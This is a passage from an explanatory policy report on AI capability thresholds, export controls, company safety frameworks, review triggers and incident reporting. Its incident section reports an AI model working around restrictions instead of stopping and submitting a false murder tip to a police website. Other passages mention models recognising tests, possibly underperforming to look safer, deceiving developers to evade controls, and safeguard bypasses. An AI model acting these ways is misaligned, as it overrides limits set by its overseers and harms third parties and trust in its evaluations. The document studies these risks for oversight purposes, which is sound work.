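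Keeping the benchmark secret is easy to defend, since a developer that knows the questions can train a model to do badly on them, but keeping the threshold secret is harder to justify. De Mooy points out that export rules have long included published technical limits, such as the length of encryption keys, while the government kept its assessment methods classified. A published limit on AI hacking ability would be less exact than a key length, but a small developer could use it to judge whether to expect a review.

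### Speed, reversal and the cost to customers

Officials sent the letter three days after the models' release, and Anthropic shut the models down in less than seven hours. By comparison, BIS took a year to stop Nvidia selling the A800 chip in China. The speed depended on Anthropic running the models on servers it controlled. If Anthropic had published the weights, a letter could have stopped it from distributing them further but could not have recalled the copies already downloaded. Emergency letters therefore give a government little power over a dangerous open model unless it acts before release.

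The letters were also quicker to undo than a list entry. The department withdrew the Anthropic controls in 18 days, whereas BIS took 18 months to delete its unenforced control on model weights. But Lutnick set no criteria for lifting the Anthropic controls, and the company had no hearing or formal appeal. In the final letter, he reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, whose specific terms remain undisclosed. Other developers cannot tell from this what they would have to do to avoid a similar letter or get one withdrawn.

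After the episode, Anthropic began drafting a scale for the severity of safeguard failures with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a bypass on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others could find it. A bypass that gives access only to what weaker models can already do would score low on the first measure. By Anthropic's own tests, the June bypass would have scored low on it too, which is unsurprising because the company proposed the scale after the event. Even so, a scale agreed in advance would have given the government something specific to prove.

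Much of the harm fell on customers, who had no part in the process. Lutnick aimed the controls at foreign nationals, but Americans also lost access, including security teams that were using the models to find flaws in their own systems. Foreign governments and companies discovered that officials in Washington could cut off a tool they relied on, and Semafor reported frustration among European officials and other allies. The controls also initially barred Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein warned that some of them might be the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem.

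In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, William Reinsch, a former head of US export controls, argues that strict controls do longer-term harm. They encourage buyers to switch to foreign products, even inferior ones, and other countries to develop them, as happened with communications satellites and encryption. He accepts that loose controls are also dangerous, because American technology will reach China and Russia one way or another. He also doubts that any technical fix is permanent. Anthropic likewise thinks a model's safeguards probably can't be made impossible to bypass, so researchers will almost certainly find other ways around them.

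Spencer Fane advises companies to prepare for another shutdown. Contracts for online services usually provide credits for short outages and a right to terminate after very long ones, but an 18-day government suspension falls between the two. The firm suggests that customers require their AI suppliers to disclose any threatened export controls and to show that a substitute model is ready.

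## Review dates and capability thresholds in company safety frameworks

AI companies publish documents called frontier safety frameworks, which set the kind of limit that the Commerce Department's letters lacked. Anthropic wrote the first in September 2023, and in May 2024 Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, became the third frontier developer to adopt one, according to the Substack analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. A company can reclassify a model within days because it runs the tests, holds the results and controls the model, and it can rewrite the thresholds almost as quickly.

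### From a capability threshold to safeguards

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July 2026, sets four capability thresholds. A model reaches the threshold for known chemical and biological weapons if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use them. It reaches the higher threshold for new weapons if a well-funded team could use it instead of recruiting one of the few hundred specialists the team would otherwise need. The other two thresholds cover AI systems that have enough access and independence to carry out serious sabotage, and AI that automates or dramatically accelerates research.

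The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April 2025, tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and sets a "High" and a "Critical" threshold for each. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now at version 3.1, dated 17 April 2026, calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Version 3.1 raised the security standard for models that people could misuse, adding protection against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups.

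Developers can't test a model continuously, and it may improve between tests, so they look for warning signs below the threshold. Anthropic's first policy did this with a buffer measured in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. Using three times as much compute with algorithms that are three times as efficient increases effective compute ninefold. Anthropic's testers had to show that a model was at least a factor of six in effective compute below the threshold, and test again after a factor of four. A model that passed should therefore have had a factor of 1.5 left when its next test was due. Google DeepMind uses an "alert threshold", set so that a model triggers it before it could reach the critical level between two rounds of tests.

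In October 2024 Anthropic reported that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer, and that its methods could not make such predictions confidently. It dropped the fixed number and instead asked its staff to argue that a model was sufficiently far from the threshold. An argument can include more evidence than a single test score, but it is harder for outsiders to check.

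At Anthropic, staff specialists now write the risk assessment, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether it is adequate. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The company needs approval from both bodies only when its case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger from other developers' models. At OpenAI, an internal safety advisory group makes a recommendation and the company's leaders decide.

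The safeguards depend on the threshold. For models that could help with known weapons, Anthropic applies a package called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). It includes classifiers that block dangerous requests, payments to outsiders who find ways around the classifiers, access controls for trusted users exempt from them, and protection against theft of the model's weights.

### What restarts an assessment

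| Framework | Time elapsed | Growth in compute | New release | Unexpected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Risk report every 3 to 6 months | No trigger | Analysis of any public model significantly more capable than those already analysed | Analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model is significantly riskier than those already analysed |
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Yearly review of the framework, no interval for tests | No trigger | Tests of new frontier models, major new agents and big changes in how people can use a model | Tests of a minor update or smaller copy that gains much more ability than expected |
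| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 (September 2025) | Regular tests, no interval | No trigger | Safety review before launch if a model has reached a critical level | Tests of any model with an exceptional jump in ability |

The Google DeepMind row gives the September 2025 testing rules. The April 2026 update mainly changed the capability levels, the security standard and the governance section.

All three companies once used compute as a trigger, but none still does. The first version of OpenAI's framework, from December 2023, called for tests whenever effective compute doubled. Google DeepMind aimed in 2024 to test after every sixfold increase and every three months of fine-tuning. Anthropic tested after a fourfold increase or three months of improvements made after training, whichever came first.

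Anthropic missed its three-month evaluation deadline by three days in 2024, reported the lapse, and then extended the interval to six months. It explained that the short interval had pushed teams to run frequent evaluations instead of making the tests more thorough and improving their methods. Some of its evaluations under that schedule had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's ability, such as letting it reason step by step. Frequent tests that understate a model's ability may be worse than occasional good ones, because they give false reassurance.

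The fourfold rule lasted until Anthropic rewrote its whole policy in February 2026. Its advantage over a fixed schedule was that it could trigger tests sooner when development sped up. At the ninefold yearly growth in the policy's own example, effective compute quadruples in about seven and a half months, so the six-month limit would come first. If progress doubled in speed, effective compute would quadruple in under four months, and the compute trigger would bring the test forward by about two months. The present rule requires a report every three to six months, however fast models improve. Anthropic relies on off-cycle analyses to account for faster progress, but it does them only when it concludes itself that a model is significantly more capable or more dangerous.

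Scheduled reports find problems that no trigger would catch. Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August 2026. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes how the company disclosed a gap in its classifiers that had gone unnoticed for eleven months, and retroactively worsened its rating for known chemical and biological weapons. It also raised its rating for sabotage by misaligned AI from "very low" to "low". The classifier gap could not have triggered a review, because nobody knew about it. It came to light because the scheduled report gave staff a reason to recheck safeguards they had assumed were working.

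### Stronger safeguards without proof

Anthropic first activated ASL-3 with the release of Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. The company had been able to rule out that any earlier model had crossed the threshold for weapons. It concluded that it could not do so for Opus 4, though it had not established that the model had crossed the threshold. In one of its trials, people who used Opus 4 to draft plans for acquiring a biological weapon did about two and a half times as well as those who had only the internet.

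OpenAI reasoned the same way two months later, when it treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biological and chemical risk without definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. It kept the model's classification but met one requirement of the higher class by publishing the sabotage report it had promised for any model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

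These companies apply safeguards when they cannot rule out a danger, whereas the European Commission adds a use to its high-risk list only if the risk is demonstrable. The companies will therefore sometimes apply safeguards to a harmless model. For weapons safeguards, this burden is fairly small. They mainly block some biologists' questions and require extra computing to run the classifiers, and customers keep the model. The same presumption was a much greater burden in June 2026, when the Commerce Department's response to an uncertain danger left Fable 5's users without the model.

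OpenAI applied the presumption to its highest level, Critical, in August 2026. Its GPT-5.6 models, first released in late June, had rated High in cybersecurity. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported that it had concluded "last night" that it could not rule out Critical ability in an upcoming model, Astra. It based this conclusion on expert assessments and tests from the previous few days. A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI later rated the model, GPT-6 Astra, as Critical.

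The warning about the successor came about six weeks after the limited release of a High model, and no yearly or half-yearly review could have been relied on to fall between them. The UK's AI Security Institute later tested GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards off and no active defenders. On 1 December it reported that the model had compromised the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, and that the result supported OpenAI's rating. OpenAI's warning was right, and it came before release. The Critical level is also meant to protect against what a model might do inside the company that built it, so the safeguards could not wait for release.

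### Anthropic's threshold for faster AI research

The remaining reclassification, in November 2026, concerned the pace of a whole company's research. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation dramatically speeds up AI progress. For the speed-up to count, Anthropic must "observe or expect" twice the rate of progress it would expect without significant help from AI, and twice the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. Automation must also plausibly explain much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still faster progress.

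Doubling here means making two years' progress in one. If effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, a doubled rate would multiply it by 81 (nine times nine). Doubling each researcher's output would not be enough, because faster researchers may still have to wait for training runs. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about twelve times faster at their own work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that the company was improving its models only about twice as fast as before.

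Anthropic let METR see internal data between 12 August and 29 October. In the public version of its August report, the company had written that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and said this was more likely too high than too low, but added that a factor above two seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR thought the public report understated the acceleration and that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

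In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that, despite the understatement, the catastrophic risk from the models in use on 15 July, the report's cutoff date, was low. It thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by then, though most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking it had not. The difference between an estimate of 1.97 and a threshold of 2 has no practical significance, since METR's own benchmark estimate for October ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the assumptions. Writing "less than 2" in those circumstances is technically accurate but gives readers the wrong impression.

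The public could not have corrected that impression from the evidence. METR was free to state its main conclusions, but according to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. Readers therefore have to trust METR more than METR thought ideal. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

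Anthropic changed its position five days after METR published. The change came in its prospectus, the document that a company files before selling shares to the public. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared three versions:

- **26 October:** the company warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened.
- **2 November:** it added that it had already failed to identify one in time, and that it might "imminently" meet the threshold.
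- **10 November:** it stated that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, and not because of anything it had observed in current models.

The determination came 118 days after 15 July, the date by which METR thought the company might already have crossed the threshold. If METR's suspicion was right, Anthropic took almost four months to recognise a change in its own laboratory, and outside reviewers had access to the data for most of that time. The threshold worked if most of the researchers were right, because the company then reclassified itself around the time it crossed or earlier.

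Anthropic had good reason to allow itself to act on expectations. Benchmark scores reflect progress only after the research behind it is finished, so a company that waits for them will always be late. But outsiders cannot test an expectation. In the filing, Anthropic did not name the future models, say how much acceleration it expected or give a date, and it had withheld forecasts, among other material, from METR's readers.

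It is also unclear which duties now apply. The policy attaches several to "highly capable" models, meaning models that Anthropic concludes have crossed the research threshold. If a risk report covers such a model and has important redactions, an outside reviewer must see the full version. If Anthropic is clearly ahead of every competitor, it must delay development until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. Yet the day before the filing, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Anthropic has therefore met the threshold without naming a model that has crossed it, and a strict reader could conclude that neither duty applies yet.

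Other measures in the policy depend less on that label. Anthropic plans to keep logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems. It also recommends much stricter controls for the whole industry at this threshold, including limits on what even a company's chief executive could do with its models. However, it writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It told investors that it was still evaluating the implications of meeting the threshold. On 2 December Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as the current policy. The next regular risk report is due by mid-February 2027.

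### Review dates set by law

Governments have begun to require reviews that companies used to promise voluntarily. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the British research centre GovAI, the companies' frameworks served as a foundation for these rules. The rules add a deadline and make companies answer to someone outside the company.

The safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all signed, has the most detailed timetable. A developer must assess its framework at least every twelve months, and sooner if there is reason to think it no longer works. The assessment covers whether the framework is adequate and whether staff have followed it. For its most capable models, the developer must also send the AI Office an updated safety report at least every six months. It can skip the update if the model has not changed, or if a more capable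 one will replace it within a month.

Alongside those dates, the Code can require a developer to reopen its report after a material change in capabilities, a serious incident or a new kind of use. If the developer deliberately changes a model in a way that requires an update, it must finish the assessment before releasing the change. Developers must also define in advance when they will run quicker tests during development, for instance after a set amount of time or training compute. This partly restores the compute triggers that the companies dropped from their own frameworks, although each developer still chooses the numbers.

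California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places the most requirements on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. They must publish a framework, follow it, and review it at least once a year. The framework must explain what would prompt an update. If they make a material change, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

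The law also requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the law's definitions, including the compute threshold. The state legislature would have to pass any change. The EU's compute threshold has no set review date.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators amended it in 2026 to bring it close to California's law, and it requires the same yearly review of frameworks. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will report on the subject every year. Companies that already comply with California's law will probably have little extra work and no new review date.

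Companies have responded by writing separate documents for regulators. On 28 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a *Frontier Governance Framework* for SB 53 and the EU Code, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach. Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework for SB 53. The legal duties to follow a framework and justify changes to it presumably apply to the compliance document, so a company may be freer to change its voluntary framework, which often contains the more ambitious promises.

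Outside rules can restore a risk category that a company has removed. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its tracked risks in April 2025, arguing that it did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found the argument unconvincing in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written a year later, has risk tiers for "harmful manipulation", one of the four risks that the EU Code requires every signatory to assess.

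### Companies that rewrite their own thresholds

Critics object that a threshold means little if the company that set it can move it when a model gets close, and they can cite plenty of past evidence.

Anthropic's first policy committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version before the rewrite, still publicly committed it not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. In February 2026 the company replaced this commitment with goals it would grade itself on and promises to pause that depend on what competitors do. Semafor described the change as a move from a binary trigger to more flexible responses. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it broke promises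 many people had relied on when making important decisions.

Anthropic has made smaller edits at convenient times. On 14 May 2025, eight days before first activating ASL-3, it narrowed the standard's security requirements so that they no longer covered model theft by sophisticated insiders. On 8 July 2026, a week before the cutoff date of the August report, it revised the threshold for automated research so that constant or slowing overall progress does not cross it, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI. An edit in April had already clarified that doubling researchers' productivity was not enough. The April and July edits both made the threshold harder to reach than some readers had supposed.

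Anthropic gave a reason for each change. It argued that insiders mattered little to the danger that ASL-3 addresses, which comes mostly from large numbers of people getting around a model's safeguards. The July edit followed from the aim of the threshold, which is to catch the point where AI begins to improve itself faster and faster. If other factors slow progress down as quickly as AI speeds it up, that point has not arrived. These are respectable arguments, and the company records every change in a public log. Four months after it narrowed the research threshold, it declared the threshold met, which a company trying to avoid its own rule would probably not have done. But the declaration appeared in a document for investors, and Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom. The company may have made the declaration more to avoid misleading shareholders than to follow its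 policy.

Changing the thresholds makes it harder to compare one review with the next. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists changes to two of the policy's four thresholds since the previous report in February. When a rating stays at "low" under a new definition, a reader cannot tell whether the risk stayed the same. A company could solve this with little extra work by rating each model under both the old and the new wording for one review cycle.

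The companies' main reply is about competition. Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused loses the ability to do safety research and influence the rest. Semafor reported that an Anthropic executive told *Time* it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". OpenAI has a similar clause that allows it to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*. OpenAI has said that it would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would announce the adjustment.

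This reply is persuasive about pauses, since competition can explain why a company will not stop when it crosses a threshold. But competition is no reason to move the threshold. A company could keep the old one and admit that it was continuing anyway. Anthropic comes close to this by separating what it will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its industry recommendations at least record the standard it would like to meet, so outsiders can measure how far short it falls.

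A second defence is that the early rules were wrong. In 2023 Anthropic treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as a trigger for stronger safeguards. A year later it decided that this ability, at the level it had chosen, did not justify them, and turned the trigger into a checkpoint that prompts more tests. Holding a company to every guess it made in 2023 would be a poor way to manage a technology that nobody understood well at the time, and would discourage other companies from setting thresholds.

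The frameworks also differ in who checks revisions. Anthropic's board must approve any change to the policy after consulting the Trust, and since April 2026 the Trust can demand an external review of a risk report. A review published in May by METR (2026) found that the February report had not adequately supported its conclusion about automated research, and Anthropic was expected to revise the public text in response. Google DeepMind's framework provides fewer such checks. The Substack analysis found its new governance section thin and still reliant on internal judgment. A forum critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because its sections on safeguards do not specify how confident the company must be that the safeguards work.

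SB 53 provides a partial outside check. A large developer that ignores its published framework breaks the law, so to depart from the framework it must change the text openly and give reasons. But the law does not require the reasons to be good, and no official can refuse a change. The AI Office can put more pressure on signatories under the Code of Practice, but it has not yet shown how closely it will examine the thresholds companies choose.

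## How reliable the signals that trigger reclassification are

An event trigger depends on a signal that should change when the risk changes. Officials and companies rely on training compute, capability tests, incident reports and warnings from experts. Any of these signals can cause a false alarm or miss a model that has become more dangerous.

### Training compute

Compute predicts ability well among models that developers trained in the same way. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability scale, and related it to training compute with a simple formula:

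capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the training methods. The researchers estimated k at about 0.17 from three generations of Meta's Llama models, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 points. For comparison, GPT-5 scored 0.56 points above GPT-4.5.

Better training methods raise b by about 0.3 points a year, so developers need less compute to reach the same score. The researchers' central estimate is that the compute needed for a given ability falls about sixfold every year. At that rate, a developer could now use about 5 × 10^22 FLOP to match a model trained with 10^25 FLOP in December 2023, when EU negotiators agreed on their threshold.

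However, the rate is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues' estimates ranged from no fall to a fiftyfold fall each year, and *The Closing Window* (2026) cites research that puts it between threefold and sixtyfold, so a regulator lowering a compute threshold once a year to keep up would not know whether to divide it by three or by sixty.

Models with similar compute also differ a lot, because developers refine them differently after the main training run. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) therefore estimates the best score that models reach at each level of compute, rather than the score of any one model. This upper limit helps identify models too small to worry about, but it holds only until somebody finds a better way to refine them.

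Reasoning training, which rewards a model for working through problems correctly, has already made training compute a less reliable signal of capability. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, written with Google DeepMind staff, the main training run accounted for 90–99% of training compute when the EU drafted the AI Act. OpenAI's o1 model then scored 77% on a test of difficult science questions, compared with 48% for GPT-4o, probably with less than 10% more training compute. The comparison is imperfect because o1 also uses more compute on each answer, and Epoch AI could only guess that OpenAI had built it on GPT-4o. In a clearer example, reasoning training raised a DeepSeek model's score on a mathematics exam from 10% to 71%, using a fifth as much compute as the main run.

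Developers can also add computation when people use the model, by having it reason for longer or try many answers and pick the best. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, compared the EU threshold, the revoked US reporting rule and the UK's emerging approach, and found that none of them counts this computation. Ansari suggests that a model using this extra computation might need only 10^24 FLOP of training to reach an ability that would otherwise need 10^26. The gains are limited, at least for older models. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that many techniques stop helping after a while, so a model at GPT-4's level might lose most of the potential benefit of 100,000 times more computation.

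Compute is the only one of the four signals available before a model exists. *Epoch AI* also notes that auditors can check it afterwards and compare it between companies. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues that regulators should use compute as the main trigger and test results to decide when to move the threshold, because capability tests can only find dangers that the testers have thought of. This argument is persuasive for the largest new models, where unfamiliar dangers are most likely to appear first, but a compute trigger is little help with a small model that has caught up with last year's large ones.

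### Capability tests

One way testers can underestimate a model is under-elicitation, which means failing to draw out an ability the model has. Results depend on the software tools and instructions the model is given, as the ARTEMIS experiment showed, and on how much computation testers allow. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, based one of its estimates of hacking ability on a limit of 2.5 million tokens. An attacker with more money could let a model run for longer.

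A second problem is saturation, which occurs when models complete nearly every task in a test and their scores no longer show how capable they are. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes this happening to the software tests of METR, where Cotra works. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete about half of the tasks that take a human expert 12 hours, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. A rule requiring stronger safeguards at 20 hours could not have been applied with confidence.

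Models may also recognise when they are being tested. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reported more signs of this than before. Recognition matters most for tests of behaviour, since a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test will seem too safe. On tests of ability, a model would have to do badly on purpose to look safer than it is.

All three problems make a dangerous model look safer than it is, so a high score is better evidence of danger than a low score is of safety. A model that breaks into a test network has shown that it can, at least under those conditions, while a model that fails may have lacked time, tools or the right instructions. Some errors make a model look more dangerous than it is, for instance when it has seen the questions during training, but testers can reduce these by writing new tasks.

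### METR's time horizons

METR's time horizon is among the most widely cited measures of AI ability. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines it as the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, where length is the time the task takes a person with relevant expertise. METR timed people on a set of tasks, then gave the same tasks to models. A one-hour horizon therefore refers to an hour of human work, not an hour of the model's running time. In 2025, METR found that the horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

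In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues estimated that models' time horizon, the length of tasks they can complete, doubles about every 3.6 months. They had added harder tasks with checkable answers, on which the best public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours. At this rate, the horizon would grow about tenfold between annual reviews of a classification, compared with a little over threefold at the older rate.

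The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual horizon estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated METR's analysis while allowing for errors in the human completion times, some of which were guesses because nobody had completed the task. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. At the current pace, horizons take more than four months to grow by a factor of 2.3, so a trigger set at a particular horizon could fire four months early or late.

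Models can also improve at an uneven rate even when the doubling time is steady. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

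The biggest doubt is whether METR's time horizon applies to work whose results are hard to check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR also asked models to design new AI tests, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons estimated from METR's chart with data on work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Naam was criticizing other people's extrapolations, not METR's own measurements, but officials could easily make the same mistake and restrict a model for an ability it does not have. This mistake is probably less likely with hacking than with research, because anybody can check whether an attack worked.

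### The UK's hardest simulated network

The AI Security Institute tests hacking ability by letting models attack simulated company networks. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a small and weakly defended network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to the institute. The institute then spent five months working with the security firm SpecterOps to build Zero Energy, a harder network with stronger security controls and, unlike the earlier networks, no weaknesses planted for models to find.

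Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results for three OpenAI models.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models also built and repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its earlier network tests.

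The test conditions favoured the models. The AI Security Institute switched off their safeguards against hacking, and its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) warns that the results do not reflect public use. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. A real security team would have had a median of 15 hours to notice the attack.

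Switching off the safeguards was the right choice for classification. Amazon's researchers got past some of Fable 5's safeguards within days of its release, so officials need to know what a model could do without them. The lack of a security team is a bigger problem, because OpenAI's "Critical" rating concerns attacks on well-defended targets. The institute still judged that the results supported the rating for both Astra models.

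Zero Energy is already close to saturated for the newest models. Every completed run by the two Astra models succeeded, so the institute can now tell them apart only by time and cost. A test by the security company Irregular is further from saturation. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model had a 39% success rate on the "Hard" challenges, which use real software and hardware, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved an "Elite" challenge. GPT-6 Astra would therefore have set off a trigger that required success on Zero Energy but not one that required solving an Elite challenge.

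### Incident reports

Reports of harm come from outside the laboratory, so they can reveal dangers that testers did not imagine. But they arrive late, and some harms may never be reported.

EU law sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents. Providers of high-risk systems report to national authorities under Article 73 of the AI Act, and developers of systemic-risk models report to the AI Office under the Code of Practice. The deadlines usually run from when the company learns of the incident.

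| Event | AI Act, Article 73 | Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days | 15 days |

Companies may send an incomplete first report and add to it later. The Article 73 deadlines will probably have little effect before the high-risk rules start to apply in December 2027.

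California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The law defines these incidents narrowly. They include, for example, a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

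An incident in Philadelphia shows how much these rules leave out. On 18 July 2026 Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, where the model submitted a form indicating that it might have information about a case. The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam.

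CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) dates Anthropic's notice to 7 October, 81 days after the model sent the tip. That is more than five times the longest deadline in the table, but Anthropic probably broke none of these rules, because nobody suffered serious harm. Even for a serious incident, the deadlines would not have limited how long the company took to discover it. The spam filter caught the tip, so the police had no reason to complain. The Commission's database of 3,791 incidents was based on news reports, which could not have mentioned the tip before Anthropic disclosed it.

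The tip did little damage by itself, but it was evidence of a behaviour that could be serious elsewhere. Anthropic wrote that most of the cases in its report involved a model working around a restriction instead of stopping. Aviation regulators collect reports of near misses because minor incidents can warn of serious ones. A rule that counts only serious harm will miss most such warnings, but one that counts every odd action by a model would give officials too many reports to handle. Requiring companies to report patterns of similar minor incidents would be a reasonable compromise.

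Real-world data is more useful where people already report it routinely. Software companies publish the serious security flaws they find, and in June 2026, 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 of them. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), that was more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April. This suggests that the ability Anthropic had reported was real, though the surge came two months after the announcement. The disclosures came from defenders, so they do not measure how many attackers were using AI.

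### Expert warnings

Experts can combine evidence that no single test covers, including confidential evidence. When METR assessed Anthropic's research in the autumn of 2026, it saw internal data that no regulator had. It still wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain. An expert warning based on such evidence, like an alert from the EU's scientific panel, can justify a closer look, but officials will need evidence they can show to a court if they want to impose duties on a company.

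Experts have also underestimated the speed of progress. In November 2025 the AI Security Institute estimated that models' hacking horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and two newer models then exceeded that trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote of the Zero Energy range, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

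Revising a forecast can introduce errors too. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the best METR horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. By March, the Opus 4.6 result made that look far too cautious, but the March revision relied heavily on this single measurement, which had a very wide margin of error. METR's 27-hour figure in November is close to the original forecast, though the comparison is rough because the tasks were different.

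### Triggers set in advance and triggers left to judgement

Companies can design around a trigger they know in advance, as Nvidia did when it built chips just below the American limits. Ansari lists ways to keep AI models under a compute threshold, such as fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing ones and adding computation at the time of use. The EU closes part of this gap by counting the computation used for fine-tuning, but it doesn't count extra computation at the time of use.

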